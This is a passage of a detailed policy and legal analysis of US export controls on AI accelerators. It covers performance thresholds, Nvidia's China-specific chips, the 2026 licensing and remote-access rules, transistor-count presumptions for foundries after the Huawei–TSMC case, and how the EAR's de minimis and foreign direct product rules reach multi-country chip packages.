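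| H20 | 2,368 | 1,028 | 4,000 | No licence | No licence | Licence, by notice | Within both |
| H200 | 15,800 | 1,028 | 4,800 | Licence | Licence | Licence | Within both |
| MI325X | 20,900 | 1,024 | 6,000 | Licence | Licence | Licence | Within both |
| B200 | 36,000 | 1,928 | 8,000 | Licence | Licence | Licence | Above both |

The H800 and H20 are within the January 2026 limits but would probably fail the 50% condition, because Nvidia made them for China. The policy therefore treats the H200 more favourably than the H20, even though the H20 has less than a sixth of the H200's TPP. Nvidia could still apply to ship H20s, as it did in 2025, but it could not rely on the new policy.

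Whether the October 2022 rule would have controlled the H20 depends on how one reads the old notes. Those notes based the bit length on the longest input or output of an operation, while the current formula uses only the inputs. The H20 multiplies 8-bit numbers but can keep the result in 32 bits, so a literal reading would give it a performance of about 9,500 and make it subject to the rule. Kendler described the limit as 300 trillion operations a second at 16 bits, which suggests that BIS did not intend this reading.

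### The B30A: half of a two-die chip

In August 2025, press reports described an Nvidia chip for China called the B30A. It would have one of the B300's two compute dies and about half of the B300's computing power and memory. The B300 is a faster successor to the B200.

A weaker version is much easier to make from a two-die product than from a single large die. Nvidia made the H20 by giving up most of the computing power of a die it could have sold as an H100. To make the B30A, it would only have to leave out the second die, and the remaining one could run at full speed. A buyer with two B30As would have about as much computing power and memory as one B300. The buyer would mainly lose the connection between the dies, which carries 10,000 gigabytes a second inside the package. Separate chips would have to use NVLink, which carries at most 1,800 gigabytes a second on the B300.

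The B30A's 4-bit speed would put it above the 2026 TPP limit of 21,000. Nvidia lists the B300 at 13,500 to 15,000 trillion dense 4-bit operations a second, depending on the version. Half that rate, multiplied by four bits, gives a TPP of 27,000 to 30,000. The 8-bit rate would give only about 18,000 to 20,000, but the rule counts the highest result. The B30A's memory bandwidth, about 4,000 gigabytes a second, would be well within the bandwidth limit.

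On these figures, the B30A falls under BIS's presumption of denial. Nvidia could change that by permanently holding the 4-bit rate below 5,250 trillion operations a second, which would bring the TPP below 21,000 without reducing 8-bit speed. A single die from the B200 would need no such change, because its 4-bit and 8-bit rates both give a TPP of about 18,000.

The other conditions are a bigger obstacle for the B30A. It was not on sale in the United States in January 2026, and as a product for China it would have no US sales to set against its exports. Nvidia would also have to certify that it was not diverting foundry capacity from US customers, which would be difficult because every B30A would use a die that could have gone into a B300. The January rule restricts cut-down versions mainly through its conditions on sales and supply, since many of them would fall within the numerical limits.

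### Licences and shipments up to December 2026

Deliveries under case-by-case review started slowly. *US licenses widen Nvidia H200 access in China, but shipments remain minimal* (Li, 2026) reported in July that more Chinese buyers had US licences but that deliveries were still negligible, with both governments scrutinising the trade. The first H200s reached ByteDance and Tencent in August, according to *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses* (James, 2026). Each company was understood to have US licences for up to 100,000 chips, most of which had to stay outside mainland China.

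By November Nvidia had stopped shipping AI chips to China. Betz (2026) reported in *Nvidia halts China AI chip shipments despite US approval* that the company had sold $2.4 billion of licensed chips from the H100 and H200 generation to China in the latest quarter but was leaving Chinese data-centre revenue out of its next forecast. Chinese demand for other Nvidia products remained strong. Downing (2026) found in *Nvidia cracks down on overseas cloud AI GPU rentals for China* that renting chips abroad and buying compliant cards were both becoming harder, and reported black-market prices of $2.8 million for a rack of B300s.

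Officials also disagreed over approvals. When the January rule came out, Under Secretary Jeffrey Kessler, who heads the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), argued in a bureau statement that controlled H200 sales would "strengthen the American technology ecosystem". Ten months later, Stanciuc (2026), in *Nvidia H200 sales to China were fast-tracked by a top US official*, relayed a report by The Information that Kessler had pushed staff to approve H200 exports, sometimes over other agencies' objections. If the report is right, the numerical limits determined which applications officials could consider, and Kessler's priorities strongly influenced which of those they approved.

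The rule of 19 November 2026 changed who needs a licence but not the TPP or PD thresholds. The Treasury Department and the National Security Council wrote it, according to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026). It addresses a gap that a commenter pointed out after the 2022 rule, namely that Chinese companies could rent computing power abroad instead of importing chips. BIS acknowledged the concern in October 2023 but took another three years to adopt a general control.

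Morrison Foerster explain that data centres that function as one count together towards the rule's limit of 12,000,000 TPP for Chinese and other arms-embargoed customers, so an operator cannot avoid the limit by splitting work among them. About 760 H200s would reach the limit, but no number of H20s would, because the H20 is still outside 3A090. Data centres that already exceed the limit have until 17 February 2027, 90 days from the effective date, to obtain a licence. The rule also tightens the presumptions for foundries and packagers. BIS is taking comments until 19 January 2027 and could still change the details.

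### Closing gaps and creating targets

The revisions arguably worked, because each one responded to a specific product and ended unlicensed sales of it. After the 2022 rule, a Chinese company could still buy an H800, with a TPP of 15,800, without a licence. After the 2023 rule, it could buy an H20, with a TPP of 2,368, which is 85% lower. The April 2025 notices then covered the memory and communication speed that had made the H20 attractive.

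On the opposite reading, exact limits give designers a target. Nvidia announced the A800 a month after the first rule, and the H20, L20 and L2 all came within 4% of a limit in the second rule. BIS took almost a year to respond to the A800 and longer for the H20. With several dies in a package, a designer has more ways to reach a target, such as removing a die, adding one, or moving a link from outside the package to inside it.

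The performance a designer gave up to meet a limit is a better measure of whether the limit worked than how close the chip comes to it. To meet the 2022 limit, Nvidia cut the A800's NVLink speed by a third but left its arithmetic performance unchanged, so the company gave up little. The H20 lost most of its arithmetic performance, which was the purpose of the 2023 rule. It was still strong at generating answers because of its memory bandwidth, which the rule did not cover. A 10% lower TPP would have made little difference to that strength.

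The delays may have mattered more than the margins, because tightening a rule does not recover chips already delivered. DeepSeek released V3, which was trained on H800s, 14 months after BIS began controlling the H800.

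## Judging unpackaged dies by transistor count

A foundry that ships wafers or bare dies often cannot know the TPP or performance density of the finished chip. In January 2025 the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) explained how this helped companies evade its controls. A customer could order dies with too few transistors to attract attention, then hire a packaging company to build them into a product that exceeded the 3A090 thresholds but that the foundry would never see.

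Even a foundry that packaged the dies itself could have trouble judging the chip's performance. Some contracts bar foundries from analysing a customer's design file, and BIS noted that performance is hard to determine from the file even when they can. Software can find the transistors in it, because there is one wherever a gate shape crosses a strip of active silicon. But to estimate TPP, an engineer would have to reconstruct the circuit to see which transistors form multipliers, then guess how fast the chip will run and which parts the maker will later disable.

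BIS therefore based its presumption about advanced dies on two facts that manufacturers can check. A foundry knows which process node it used, and it can work with the packager to determine how many transistors the finished package contains.

### The TSMC dies in Huawei's accelerators

TSMC stopped supplying Huawei in September 2020, when a US rule aimed at Huawei took effect. In October 2024 the research firm TechInsights took apart an Ascend 910B, one of Huawei's AI accelerators, and found a processor die that TSMC had made. TSMC alerted the US Commerce Department. According to Reuters, the die matched one TSMC had made for Sophgo, a Chinese chip designer affiliated with the bitcoin-mining company Bitmain, and TSMC stopped shipping to Sophgo. Sophgo denied having any direct or indirect business with Huawei.

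Government officials told the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington research institute, that TSMC had made more than two million of these dies and that Huawei had them all. Lennart Heim, then a researcher at RAND, estimated nearly three million. Huawei's next accelerator uses two such dies, so even the lower figure would be enough for about a million accelerators.

In November 2024 the Commerce Department ordered TSMC to stop shipping certain AI chips made at 7 nm or below to Chinese customers. Two months later BIS added Sophgo and 15 other entities to the Entity List. Reuters reported in April 2025 that TSMC might have to pay $1 billion or more to settle the US investigation. The law allows a fine of up to twice the value of the illegal transactions, so $1 billion would imply sales of at least $500 million. TSMC said it was cooperating and had not supplied Huawei since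 September 2020.

The Straits Times' *TSMC tightens China AI chip curbs* (2026) reports that TSMC's latest guidance requires closer checks on customers' parent companies, major shareholders, packaging providers and shipping routes. The checks also cover orders placed through subsidiaries or intermediaries in Taiwan, the United States, Europe, Japan and South-east Asia.

### What a foundry has to presume

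The January 2025 rule added a note to 3A090.a that foundries and OSATs had to follow from 31 January. The note covers logic dies made at the 16/14 nm node or below, or with non-planar transistors. A foundry or OSAT that exports such a die, or transfers it to another company in the same country, must presume that the die falls under 3A090.a and was designed or marketed for data centres. Without the data-centre presumption, a phone or gaming chip with a TPP below 4,800 would be outside the entry.

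No one else has to make these presumptions, so a designer or distributor that holds the finished chip classifies it by TPP and PD as usual. The presumptions also do not apply to computers and assemblies under 4A090. BIS expected the note to matter mainly when a foundry ships dies to a designer or a packaging company.

A foundry or OSAT can overcome the presumption in three ways:

| Who vouches for the die | What they attest |
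|---|---|
| An approved or authorized designer | TPP and PD that put the chip outside 3A090.a |
| The foundry, if it packages the die outside Macau and Country Group D:5 | A transistor count below the limit for the finished package |
| An approved OSAT, if it packages the die | A transistor count below the limit for the finished package |

An assurance from any other customer is not enough. The limit is 30 billion transistors. For packages without HBM, it rises to 35 billion for exports completed in 2027 and to 40 billion from 2029. The text gives no figure for 2028, so read literally, the limit drops back to 30 billion that year, which BIS probably did not intend.

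A worse error appears in the note's last paragraph, which covers the dies that a foundry must presume to be controlled when no approved designer vouches for them. It describes these dies as going into packages with a transistor count *below* 30 billion. This contradicts the rest of the note and the Bureau of Industry and Security's (BIS) own explanation of the rule, which refers to packages *exceeding* the limit. BIS reprinted the whole entry in February 2025 to correct a different mistake but left this one in.

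BIS did correct a mistake in the table of licence requirements, which had originally applied a requirement to everything in 3A090 except paragraph a, the paragraph the rule was about. The corrected table required a licence to send 3A090.a items anywhere in the world, though BIS explained that in practice this applied only to dies under the presumption. Other 3A090.a items still needed a licence only for Country Groups D:1, D:4 and D:5. A die could therefore need a licence to move between two companies in Taiwan while a foundry held it, but not for the same trip once its designer had it. BIS rescinded the worldwide requirement in November 2026, so the destination and the headquarters of the companies involved should again determine whether a die under the presumption needs a licence.

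A low transistor count removes the presumption that a chip falls under 3A090, but the ordinary tests still apply. If a foundry knows that a package with 25 billion transistors has a TPP of 5,000, the chip is still controlled.

### Approved and authorized designers

Under the first option, BIS accepts the designer's own figures without a transistor count because it has vetted the company. The initial list had 33 approved designers, including Nvidia, AMD, Apple, Qualcomm, Boeing and the payments company Block. The list of approved OSATs had 24 companies, including TSMC, Samsung, Intel, Amkor and ASE.

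A committee of US agencies decides which companies to add to the lists. It considers each company's compliance record, ownership, relationships with US and foreign companies, and ability to prevent diversion. Companies with their headquarters or ultimate parent in Macau or a D:5 country cannot join either list, because BIS reasoned that they might face "significant pressure to provide inaccurate information" to foundries. Rejection does not trigger any new licence requirement for the company.

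Tongfu, the Chinese firm that packages many of AMD's processors, therefore cannot become an approved OSAT. AMD can still use it because AMD is an approved designer and can attest to the TPP and PD of its own dies. An unlisted designer that wanted to use Tongfu would not have this option.

BIS created the category of authorized designers so that companies outside the list would not have to stop work while they applied. Until 13 April 2026, the category covered any designer headquartered in Taiwan or in Country Group A:1 or A:5 (mostly US partners), provided that the designer was not located in Macau or a D:5 country and had no ultimate parent there. The designer also had to supply its foundry with information, including product names and quantities, for the foundry to pass on to BIS every quarter. The foundry fills in a form about each such customer, stating, for example, whether the final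 destination is a freight forwarder and whether anyone seems to be paying too much.

Since 13 April 2026, a designer has also needed a pending application for approved status to be authorized, and its authorization ends 180 days after it applied. A company that applied on 14 April would have lost its authorization on 11 October if BIS had not yet approved it. On 19 November, when the latest rule took effect, only companies that had applied since late May could still be authorized.

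Read literally, the wording puts early applicants at a disadvantage. If a company applied in September 2025 and was still waiting the following April, its 180 days had already run out, so it lost its authorization at once, while a company that first applied in April got another six months.

### From die area to transistor count

The Bureau of Industry and Security gives foundries and OSATs two ways to count. The quick one multiplies area by density:

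approximated transistor count of a die = transistor density of the process × die area

The "aggregated approximated transistor count" is then the sum of the results for all the logic dies in the package that are at 16/14 nm or below, or have non-planar transistors. The foundry or OSAT compares this sum with the limit. If the quick method gives a figure that is too high, the company can instead count the transistors in the design file with standard verification software.

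Density here means the number of transistors that *can* fit in a square millimetre on that process, not the number in the particular die. The note does not list any values. Using commonly published estimates for TSMC's processes, the limits translate into these areas:

| Process | Transistors per mm² (millions) | Area for 30 billion (mm²) | Area for 35 billion (mm²) | Area for 40 billion (mm²) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
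| 16 nm | 29 | 1,034 | 1,207 | 1,379 |
| 7 nm | 91 | 330 | 385 | 440 |
| 5 nm | 138 | 217 | 254 | 290 |

A 16 nm die at the reticle limit would have roughly 25 billion transistors, so only a package with several dies could exceed the 30 billion threshold. At 5 nm, a single die a quarter of that size is enough.

The result also depends on the assumed transistor density. Some early estimates for TSMC's 5 nm process were as high as 171 million transistors per square millimetre, which would lower the area needed for 30 billion transistors from 217 to 175 square millimetres. Two packagers using different estimates could therefore disagree about whether a 200-square-millimetre die holds 30 billion transistors. The foundry is best placed to know the actual density, but an outside packager depends on the foundry to share it.

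The Huawei dies would have been far above the limit by this method. Their commonly reported area is about 665 square millimetres, which at 7 nm gives about 61 billion transistors. Sophgo could not have become an approved or authorized designer, so TSMC would have needed a licence no matter how Sophgo described the chip.

### The earlier warning sign

Before 2025, BIS relied on a "red flag", a warning sign that obliges an exporter to ask questions. Under the October 2023 rule, a foundry had to investigate if the product would have both more than 50 billion transistors and HBM. If it could not resolve its doubts, it was supposed to ask BIS for guidance or apply for a licence.

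A foundry that ships bare dies may not know whether a packager will later add HBM. The warning sign's threshold of 50 billion transistors was also too high. BIS concluded that chips with fewer transistors could meet the performance thresholds in 3A090, and foundries could not use the warning sign to check what customers told them about such chips.

Suppose a customer orders 7 nm dies of 540 square millimetres, each with about 49 billion transistors, estimated from their area. If they have the A100's performance density, each has a TPP of about 3,260 and already falls under 3A090.a.2. Two in one package would have a TPP of about 6,500. The foundry would see dies that are each just below the old warning level, whereas the new method counts all of the package's roughly 98 billion transistors.

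The presumption also differs from a red flag in its legal effect. A red flag left the decision with the foundry, which could go ahead once the customer gave a satisfactory explanation. Under the presumption, an explanation from an unlisted customer makes no difference.

### How far the count misses

Using the densest possible packing makes the quick method err on the high side for most chips. Bureau of Industry and Security officials accepted this, because a result below the limit then gives the foundry confidence that the true figure is below it too. The error can be large:

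| Product | Estimate from area (billions) | Maker's count (billions) |
|---|---|---|
| Nvidia A100 | 75 | 54 |
| Nvidia H100 | 112 | 80 |
| AMD MI300X | 285 | 153 |
| AMD Ryzen 9 7950X | 33 | 16 |

The estimate is least accurate for products with separate input/output dies. Circuits that drive signals off a die need large transistors and room for contacts, so they hold far fewer transistors than the process allows. In the MI300X, the four input/output dies, which do none of the arithmetic, account for more than half of the estimate.

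The Ryzen is an ordinary desktop processor with two 5 nm compute dies and a 6 nm input/output die. Estimated from die area, its transistor count exceeds 30 billion, about twice the real number. AMD can vouch for the chip because it is an approved designer, but an unlisted company with the same product would need the packager to count the transistors from the design file. Because the chip has no HBM, the 35 billion limit that applies from 2027 would let it pass on the area estimate alone.

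Cache does no arithmetic either, but its memory cells are small and regular and can be packed more tightly than other logic. The extra cache die in AMD's first stacked processors has about 4.7 billion transistors in 41 square millimetres of 7 nm silicon. At 91 million per square millimetre, the quick method gives only 3.7 billion. A foundry that used a figure for general logic could undercount the transistors in a die that is mostly cache, so a low estimate would be less reliable than BIS assumed.

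Even an exact transistor count would be a poor measure of AI performance. The Ryzen has a TPP of around 100. The H100 has a TPP of 15,800 and 80 billion transistors. At the same ratio, a chip with just under 30 billion transistors would have a TPP of about 5,900, above the highest threshold in 3A090. The foundry could truthfully attest to that chip's transistor count, and the presumption would no longer apply.

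BIS wrote in January 2025 that a package below the limit of 30 billion transistors was "very unlikely" to be an advanced AI chip. That claim was reasonable for the 7 nm designs then in question. A chip with 30 billion transistors and the A100's ratio of TPP to transistors would have a TPP of about 2,760, well below the A100's but still within 3A090.a.2. The claim is much less convincing for designs as efficient as the H100, which was already more than two years old when the rule came out.

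The higher limits for packages without HBM will widen this gap. Nvidia's L4, a small data-centre card from 2023, has 35.8 billion transistors and uses ordinary graphics memory. Its TPP is about 1,940 and its PD is about 6.6, so it falls under 3A090.a.2. If the packager counted transistors from the design file, an unlisted designer's chip with the same figures would exceed the transistor limit in 2027 but not in 2029.

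The count also covers only one package at a time. A designer could have two chips packaged separately, each with 29 billion transistors, and solder them to one board later. Under CSET's reading of the rules, their TPPs would be added together, but the OSAT that packaged them would have no reason to combine their transistor counts. The method works well for the case BIS described, in which small dies end up in one large package, but is much less effective against a company that buys many small packages.

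### The change of November 2026

On 19 November 2026, BIS closed both transistor-count routes to a large group of designers. According to *美, 동남아 우회 AI칩 '패스트트랙' 닫았다…韓 파운드리·후공정 악영향 우려* (이, 2026), a report in the South Korean newspaper Electronic Times, the exclusion applies if a designer is located in, or its ultimate parent is headquartered in, a country in Group D:1, D:4 or D:5. It also applies to Singapore, Malaysia, Indonesia, Thailand and Brazil. Morrison Foerster also says the affected routes depend on where the designer is located or where its ultimate parent is headquartered.

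These designers can now overcome the presumption only if they are approved or authorized. A company with a Chinese parent cannot be either, so its foundry needs a licence for every die at 16/14 nm or below, however few transistors the die has. A Singaporean company can apply for approval, but it cannot be authorized while it waits because Singapore is in neither of the qualifying country groups.

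| Designer of a 7 nm chip with 10 billion transistors | Before 19 November 2026 | Since 19 November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Approved US company | Designer's figures suffice | Designer's figures suffice |
| Unlisted German start-up | Transistor count suffices | Transistor count suffices |
| Unlisted Singaporean company | Transistor count suffices | Approval or licence |
| Singaporean subsidiary of a Chinese company | Transistor count suffices | Licence |
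| Company in China | Transistor count suffices | Licence |

The table assumes that the foundry or an approved OSAT packages the chip, and leaves out any other restriction on a particular company.

The Bureau of Industry and Security justified the change by saying it would give the government "critical oversight" of companies in certain countries that use advanced factories elsewhere. 이 describes a more specific concern, that Chinese investors would set up front companies in South-east Asia, divide their designs to stay under the transistor limit and have Korean or Taiwanese foundries make them. The arithmetic supports that concern, since a capable AI chip can have a truthful count under the limit. A transistor count also can't show who will receive the chip, and the central deception in the Huawei case was about the recipient.

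Chinese companies seem to have been using these routes. According to a source quoted in a Reuters report published by The Straits Times, some Chinese AI chip designers still had access to TSMC's 7 nm process until the day the rule took effect. Reuters could not verify how TSMC came to make those chips. TSMC has now told staff to halt affected orders at 16 nm and below unless the customer gets a US licence.

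TSMC's guidance is stricter than the presumption requires. It generally limits the affected Chinese designers to 28 nm and 40 nm processes, and only for chips without HBM or advanced packaging. The presumption does not cover dies made on those planar processes, and a package made only of them has no performance density under the 3A090 formula. TSMC has in effect closed that gap for its own customers, perhaps because another Huawei case would hurt it more than turning away some older chips.

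Morales (2026), in *TSMC reportedly pauses shipments to Chinese designers*, reported that smartphone, television and car chips are also at risk, because the presumption starts at nodes about a decade old. Xiaomi's XRING O1 phone processor, which TSMC makes at 3 nm, has 19 billion transistors on a die of about 109 square millimetres. Under the old routes, TSMC or an approved OSAT could have vouched for such a chip. Now the foundry has to presume that a phone processor is for data centres. Xiaomi could classify the finished chip correctly, but only after the foundry had a licence to deliver it.

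According to a Nikkei Asia report cited in Faisal (2026), *TSMC and Samsung Pause Chip Shipments to China*, TSMC paused shipments to several Chinese and non-Chinese designers while it reviewed whether they complied. Samsung also told affected customers that it would stop certain deliveries while it sought licences.

### Objections from designers, foundries and packagers

Most of the detailed criticism dates from the first version of the rule. SIA's *Comments of the Semiconductor Industry Association On The Interim Final Rule* (2025) objected that one of the routes required an attestation nobody could properly give. The foundry needs the attestation from an approved OSAT before shipping it the dies for packaging, when the OSAT can only report what the customer plans. The OSAT could update its answer after assembly, but the foundry would already have shipped the dies. SIA asked BIS to drop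 the requirement for foundry shipments to approved OSATs.

SIA also pointed out that a company that only tests chips cannot confirm how many transistors are in a package. BIS's definitions treat testing and packaging firms alike, and several approved OSATs, such as Ardentec and Doosan Tesna, mainly do testing. SIA wanted the attestation to come from whoever does the assembly.

The wording on dummy transistors, which SIA wanted left out of the count, can affect the result. BIS tells companies that use the design file to count "both active and passive" transistors, which could well include dummies, although SIA read the note as giving no guidance on them. The quick method cannot separate dummies from other transistors.

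Foundries often prototype several customers' designs on one wafer to split the cost of a trial run. SIA asked for an exemption for these multi-project wafers, or at least for runs of up to 600 bare dies or 10 wafers per customer. Six hundred dies as powerful as the A100 would have a combined TPP of about 3 million, a quarter of the level at which the November rule restricts data centres serving Chinese companies. One such run would have limited use in training large models, but a customer could order several. SIA pointed out that each die's transistor count is fixed once the foundry has cut the wafer, but BIS was worried about packagers combining dies afterwards.

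The requested exemption for a foundry's own test chips is easier to accept because the chips go to a packager and then return to the foundry, and no customer receives them. SIA proposed wording that covered only chips returned this way.

Designers have more at stake in who gets onto the lists. SIA asked BIS to confirm that approval of a US company also covers its wholly owned subsidiaries, wherever they are, and warned that foreign packagers would otherwise take their business. The question has mattered more since November 2026, because many chip companies have design or packaging operations in Singapore and Malaysia. A subsidiary there that was not covered by its parent's approval could no longer rely on a transistor count for its own designs.

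Small designers had relied on the transistor count most, according to 이, because they had not obtained approved status. Losing these customers would also hurt the foundries and packagers that serve them. Six of the 24 approved OSATs are South Korean, and their approval is now less useful because they can no longer vouch for chips from designers in the excluded countries. SIA's proposed exemption for chips below 10 billion transistors would have spared many of the small designers' orders. BIS has not adopted it, and a general exemption would have to address small dies that a customer intends to combine.

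The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) expected the original rule to be a modest burden, estimating 375 extra licence applications a year, along with 1,704 other submissions that would take 385 hours in total. But BIS made those estimates when designers everywhere could still use the transistor count. Phone, television and car chips could require many more applications.

SIA's broader objection is that strict US rules encourage customers to design out American technology and turn to suppliers the rules don't reach. For the November change, the obvious alternative is SMIC, China's largest foundry, which has made 14 nm chips since 2019 and 7 nm chips since about 2021. Orders that TSMC refuses could give SMIC revenue and experience. They could also compete with Huawei's AI processors for SMIC's limited advanced capacity, so restricting phone chips, whatever their transistor count, might slow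 Chinese AI production.

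## Origin and jurisdiction when dies come from several countries

US export law can apply to a chip made abroad if it contains American parts or was made with American tools or software. Moving an order from TSMC to SMIC does not by itself put the chip beyond that law, because SMIC uses American tools too. Customs offices assign each import a single country of origin, which helps determine the duty, and they don't consider whose machines the factory used. A package can therefore be subject to US export law even if no customs office would list the United States as its country of origin.

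Suppose a German company designs a data-centre accelerator and buys the parts in three countries. An OSAT in Malaysia assembles and tests the package. The prices below are invented.

| Part or step | Country | Cost to the designer |
|---|---|---|
| Processor die, 5 nm | Taiwan | $500 |
| Input/output die, 14 nm | China | $50 |
| High-bandwidth memory | South Korea | $1,200 |
| Assembly and testing | Malaysia | $250 |
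| Finished package | | sells for $10,000 |

The processor die does all the arithmetic and has a TPP of 6,000, so the package falls under 3A090.a.

### Three routes into US export law

BIS's *Part 734*, which defines the scope of the EAR, covers a package like this by three main routes:

- **Origin or presence.** The EAR cover US-origin items anywhere in the world, and any item in the United States, even one passing through on its way between two other countries.
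- **US content.** They cover a foreign-made item if controlled US-origin parts make up more than a set share of its value. Below that share, the de minimis rule exempts it.
- **US technology or tools.** They cover certain foreign-made items produced with US technology, software or equipment, under the foreign direct product rule.

One route is enough. An exporter who shows that a package has little US content still has to check how its suppliers made it.

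An item can be subject to the EAR and still be sold without a licence. If the German company sells the package to a German-owned data centre in Frankfurt, US law may apply, but the sale needs no licence under 3A090. A sale to a Chinese-owned data centre in the same city would need one. So would sales to most buyers in Malaysia, because the November 2026 rule added a licence requirement for advanced chips sent there. Morrison Foerster notes that the requirement also covers transfers within Malaysia, so the package could need a US licence without leaving the country where the OSAT assembled it.

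The requirement also affects the processor die when it is shipped for assembly, because the die alone meets the 3A090.a threshold. The November rule kept a licence exception, Advanced Compute Manufacturing, which may cover the shipment if the companies involved qualify.

The origin-or-presence route doesn't apply to the package as described, because no part comes from the United States and the package never goes there. It would apply if the designer used BIS's January 2026 policy for sales to China, which requires chips to ship from the United States.

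### How much US content is too much

The de minimis calculation counts only US-origin parts that would need a licence if sent on their own to the package's destination. It doesn't count US technology used to design a chip. The exporter divides the total fair market value of the counted parts, usually the price the manufacturer paid, by the market value of the finished product. The limit is 25% for most destinations, including China, and 10% for a few under stricter embargoes, such as Iran.

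The example package has a US share of zero. Now suppose that TSMC made the processor die at its Arizona fab and that the memory also came from a US plant. Both parts would need a licence for China, so for a sale there the US share would be:

($500 + $1,200) ÷ $10,000 = 17%

That is still under the limit. If the package sold for $6,000, the same parts would make up 28% and the package would be subject to the EAR. A high profit margin therefore helps an exporter stay below the limit without changing how much of the technology is American. Making the input/output die in the United States would normally add nothing to the share, because that die would not need a licence for China on its own.

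This calculation assumes that assembly in Malaysia creates a foreign-made product. The EAR do not define "US-origin", and someone could argue that an Arizona die packaged in Malaysia is still a US-origin item. The EAR would then cover the packaged chip whatever the die's share of its value. This argument is strongest for a package with one die, where the OSAT adds little besides a case and contacts, and weaker for one that joins dies and memory from several countries.

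### The November 2026 exception to de minimis

Before November 2026, the de minimis rule already had exceptions for some computers and chipmaking machines. For example, certain chipmaking machines bound for China cannot qualify as de minimis if they contain a single listed US-origin integrated circuit, however small the US share. As of April 2026, BIS had not written a similar exception for 3A090 chips.

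The rule of 19 November added what Morrison Foerster describe as a "see-through" provision, limited to large data centres that serve companies headquartered in China or other arms-embargoed countries. Under it, officials look through the finished product to the US-origin chip inside. A company that re-exports or transfers the product can't rely on the de minimis rule if anyone in the supply chain has knowledge of a prohibited use.

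A foreign server maker might put eight US-made accelerators, at $25,000 each, into a system that sells for $1 million. The accelerators make up 20% of the system's value, so this route alone would not have brought it under the EAR. Under the new provision, the accelerators count in full if the system is going to a data centre covered by the control. A data centre would exceed the control's threshold of 12,000,000 TPP with just over 2,000 of the packages in the example.

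The provision covers US-origin items and leaves out separate HBM stacks. It would therefore apply to the example only if the processor die came from Arizona, and a US-made input/output die would not trigger it. The foreign direct product rule already covers most accelerators and the servers built around them, so the new provision matters mainly when a company has used a controlled US chip but claims it made the finished product without US technology.

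The data-centre control depends on jurisdiction over the chips. According to Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026), BIS issued an advisory opinion in 2009 that supplying computing capacity through the cloud was not subject to the EAR, and reaffirmed it in 2014. The November rule narrows the effect of that position without fully reversing it. It regulates the export and transfer of the chips, including a later change in how a data centre uses them. As far as this control is concerned, an operator whose chips were outside the EAR could still rent them to anyone.

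### One tester can be enough

The foreign direct product rule usually decides whether US law covers an accelerator. The version for advanced computing applies to items under 3A090, 4A090 and the related .z paragraphs, bound for anywhere in the world. Such an item is covered if it meets either of two conditions:

- It is the "direct product" of listed technology or software that is itself subject to the EAR.
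- A plant outside the United States produced it, and either the plant or a "major component" of the plant is the direct product of listed US technology or software.

The list includes 3E991, which covers fairly ordinary electronics technology, so the tools involved need not be advanced. A tool built outside the United States, for example in the Netherlands, also counts if it is the direct product of listed US technology.

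A "major component" of a factory can be a single machine. The definition covers equipment essential to production, including test equipment, and BIS considers any equipment involved in any production stage essential. BIS's *§ 734.9 Foreign-Direct Product (FDP) Rules* lists assembly, inspection and testing among those stages.

Teradyne, a US company, makes testers that chip factories use worldwide. If the Malaysian OSAT tests the finished packages on one, and the tester is the direct product of listed US technology, the packages are subject to the EAR wherever the dies came from. An OSAT that also had Japanese testers might argue that only the units tested on the Teradyne machine are covered, but it would need records for each unit and would have to show that every other machine on the line was free of listed US technology.

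Design software is a less certain basis for jurisdiction. The EAR define a direct product as the "immediate" result of using technology or software, and the immediate result of laying out a circuit is a design file rather than a chip. BIS nevertheless treats the use of US design software as a reason to presume that an advanced chip is covered. Exporters seldom have a reason to contest this, because nearly every fab and packaging plant uses US machines.

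### Whether one die is enough

Suppose the Malaysian plant has no equipment based on listed US technology, but TSMC made the processor die with American machines. The die is covered because it meets the 3A090 threshold and came from a plant with US tools. It is less clear that the finished package is also covered.

The rule arguably covers the package because the package is an integrated circuit and making the die is one stage of its production. In a note to a different foreign direct product rule, BIS counts the fab's work on the wafer as part of producing a chip, along with later assembly, testing and packaging. On this reading, using American equipment at any one of those stages is enough to bring the package under the rule.

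The case against it comes from wording BIS used elsewhere. Its rules for chipmaking machines cover a machine produced with US technology, and also one that contains a chip produced that way. The rule for advanced computing has only the first test. An exporter could argue that BIS left out the "contains" test deliberately, so a package assembled with no US equipment is a new item, even though it contains a covered die.

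The argument for coverage is stronger for the processor die, because it supplies all the performance that puts the package under 3A090. In a one-die package it would be odd to say that the foundry had not produced the circuit. Applied to the $50 input/output die, the same argument has the strange result that a foreign-made part can have a greater effect than an American one. Suppose the Chinese fab that makes this die is the only one using US tools. If making any die counts as producing the package, that part brings a $10,000 accelerator under US law. If the same die came from a plant in New York, it would be uncontrolled US-origin content worth half a percent of the package, and the package would be exempt.

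| What links the package to the United States | Is the finished package subject to the EAR? |
|---|---|
| A tester in Malaysia based on listed US technology | Yes |
| US tools at the Taiwanese fab only | Probably |
| US tools at the Chinese fab only | Arguable |
| US tools at the Korean memory plant only | Arguable |
| A US-made input/output die and nothing else | No |
| US-made processor and memory, sold for $10,000 | Not through US content alone |
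| The same parts, sold for $6,000 | Yes, for a sale to China |

The uncertain rows rarely occur in practice. A designer would have to take dies from fabs that use a lot of relevant US technology and package them on an assembly line that uses none. The Bureau of Industry and Security maintained in January 2025 that making advanced-node chips requires US technology, software and tools. An exporter with such a package would be unwise to assume that it could be shipped freely.

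The input/output die has no TPP of its own, so the advanced computing rule would not cover it before assembly, apart from the presumption BIS applies to foundries. A wider foreign direct product rule, with no performance test, could cover it sooner if a company marked "footnote 4" on the Entity List were involved. This rule covers any item made with the listed technology or tools if someone knows that the company will buy it or that it will go into a product the company ordered. In October 2023, BIS added 13 Chinese entities involved in advanced chips to the Entity List with this footnote. If one of them had ordered the example package, both the Taiwanese die and the Chinese one could be subject to the EAR on the way to Malaysia, regardless of their computing performance.

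### Who knows which tools were used

The Malaysian OSAT knows its own machines but not those at the fabs in Taiwan and China. BIS publishes a model certificate in which a supplier states that its product would be subject to the EAR if later sales met the conditions of a foreign direct product rule. The certificate is optional, and a buyer who has one still has to investigate warning signs. In April 2026 its wording was also out of date, because it described the advanced computing rule as limited to certain country groups when the rule covered every destination. Morrison Foerster confirms that the November rule kept the worldwide scope.

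A company may not rely on a BIS classification or advisory opinion as a determination that its item is subject to the EAR. The designer could receive a letter classifying the package under 3A090.a and still have to work out for itself whether the EAR applied.

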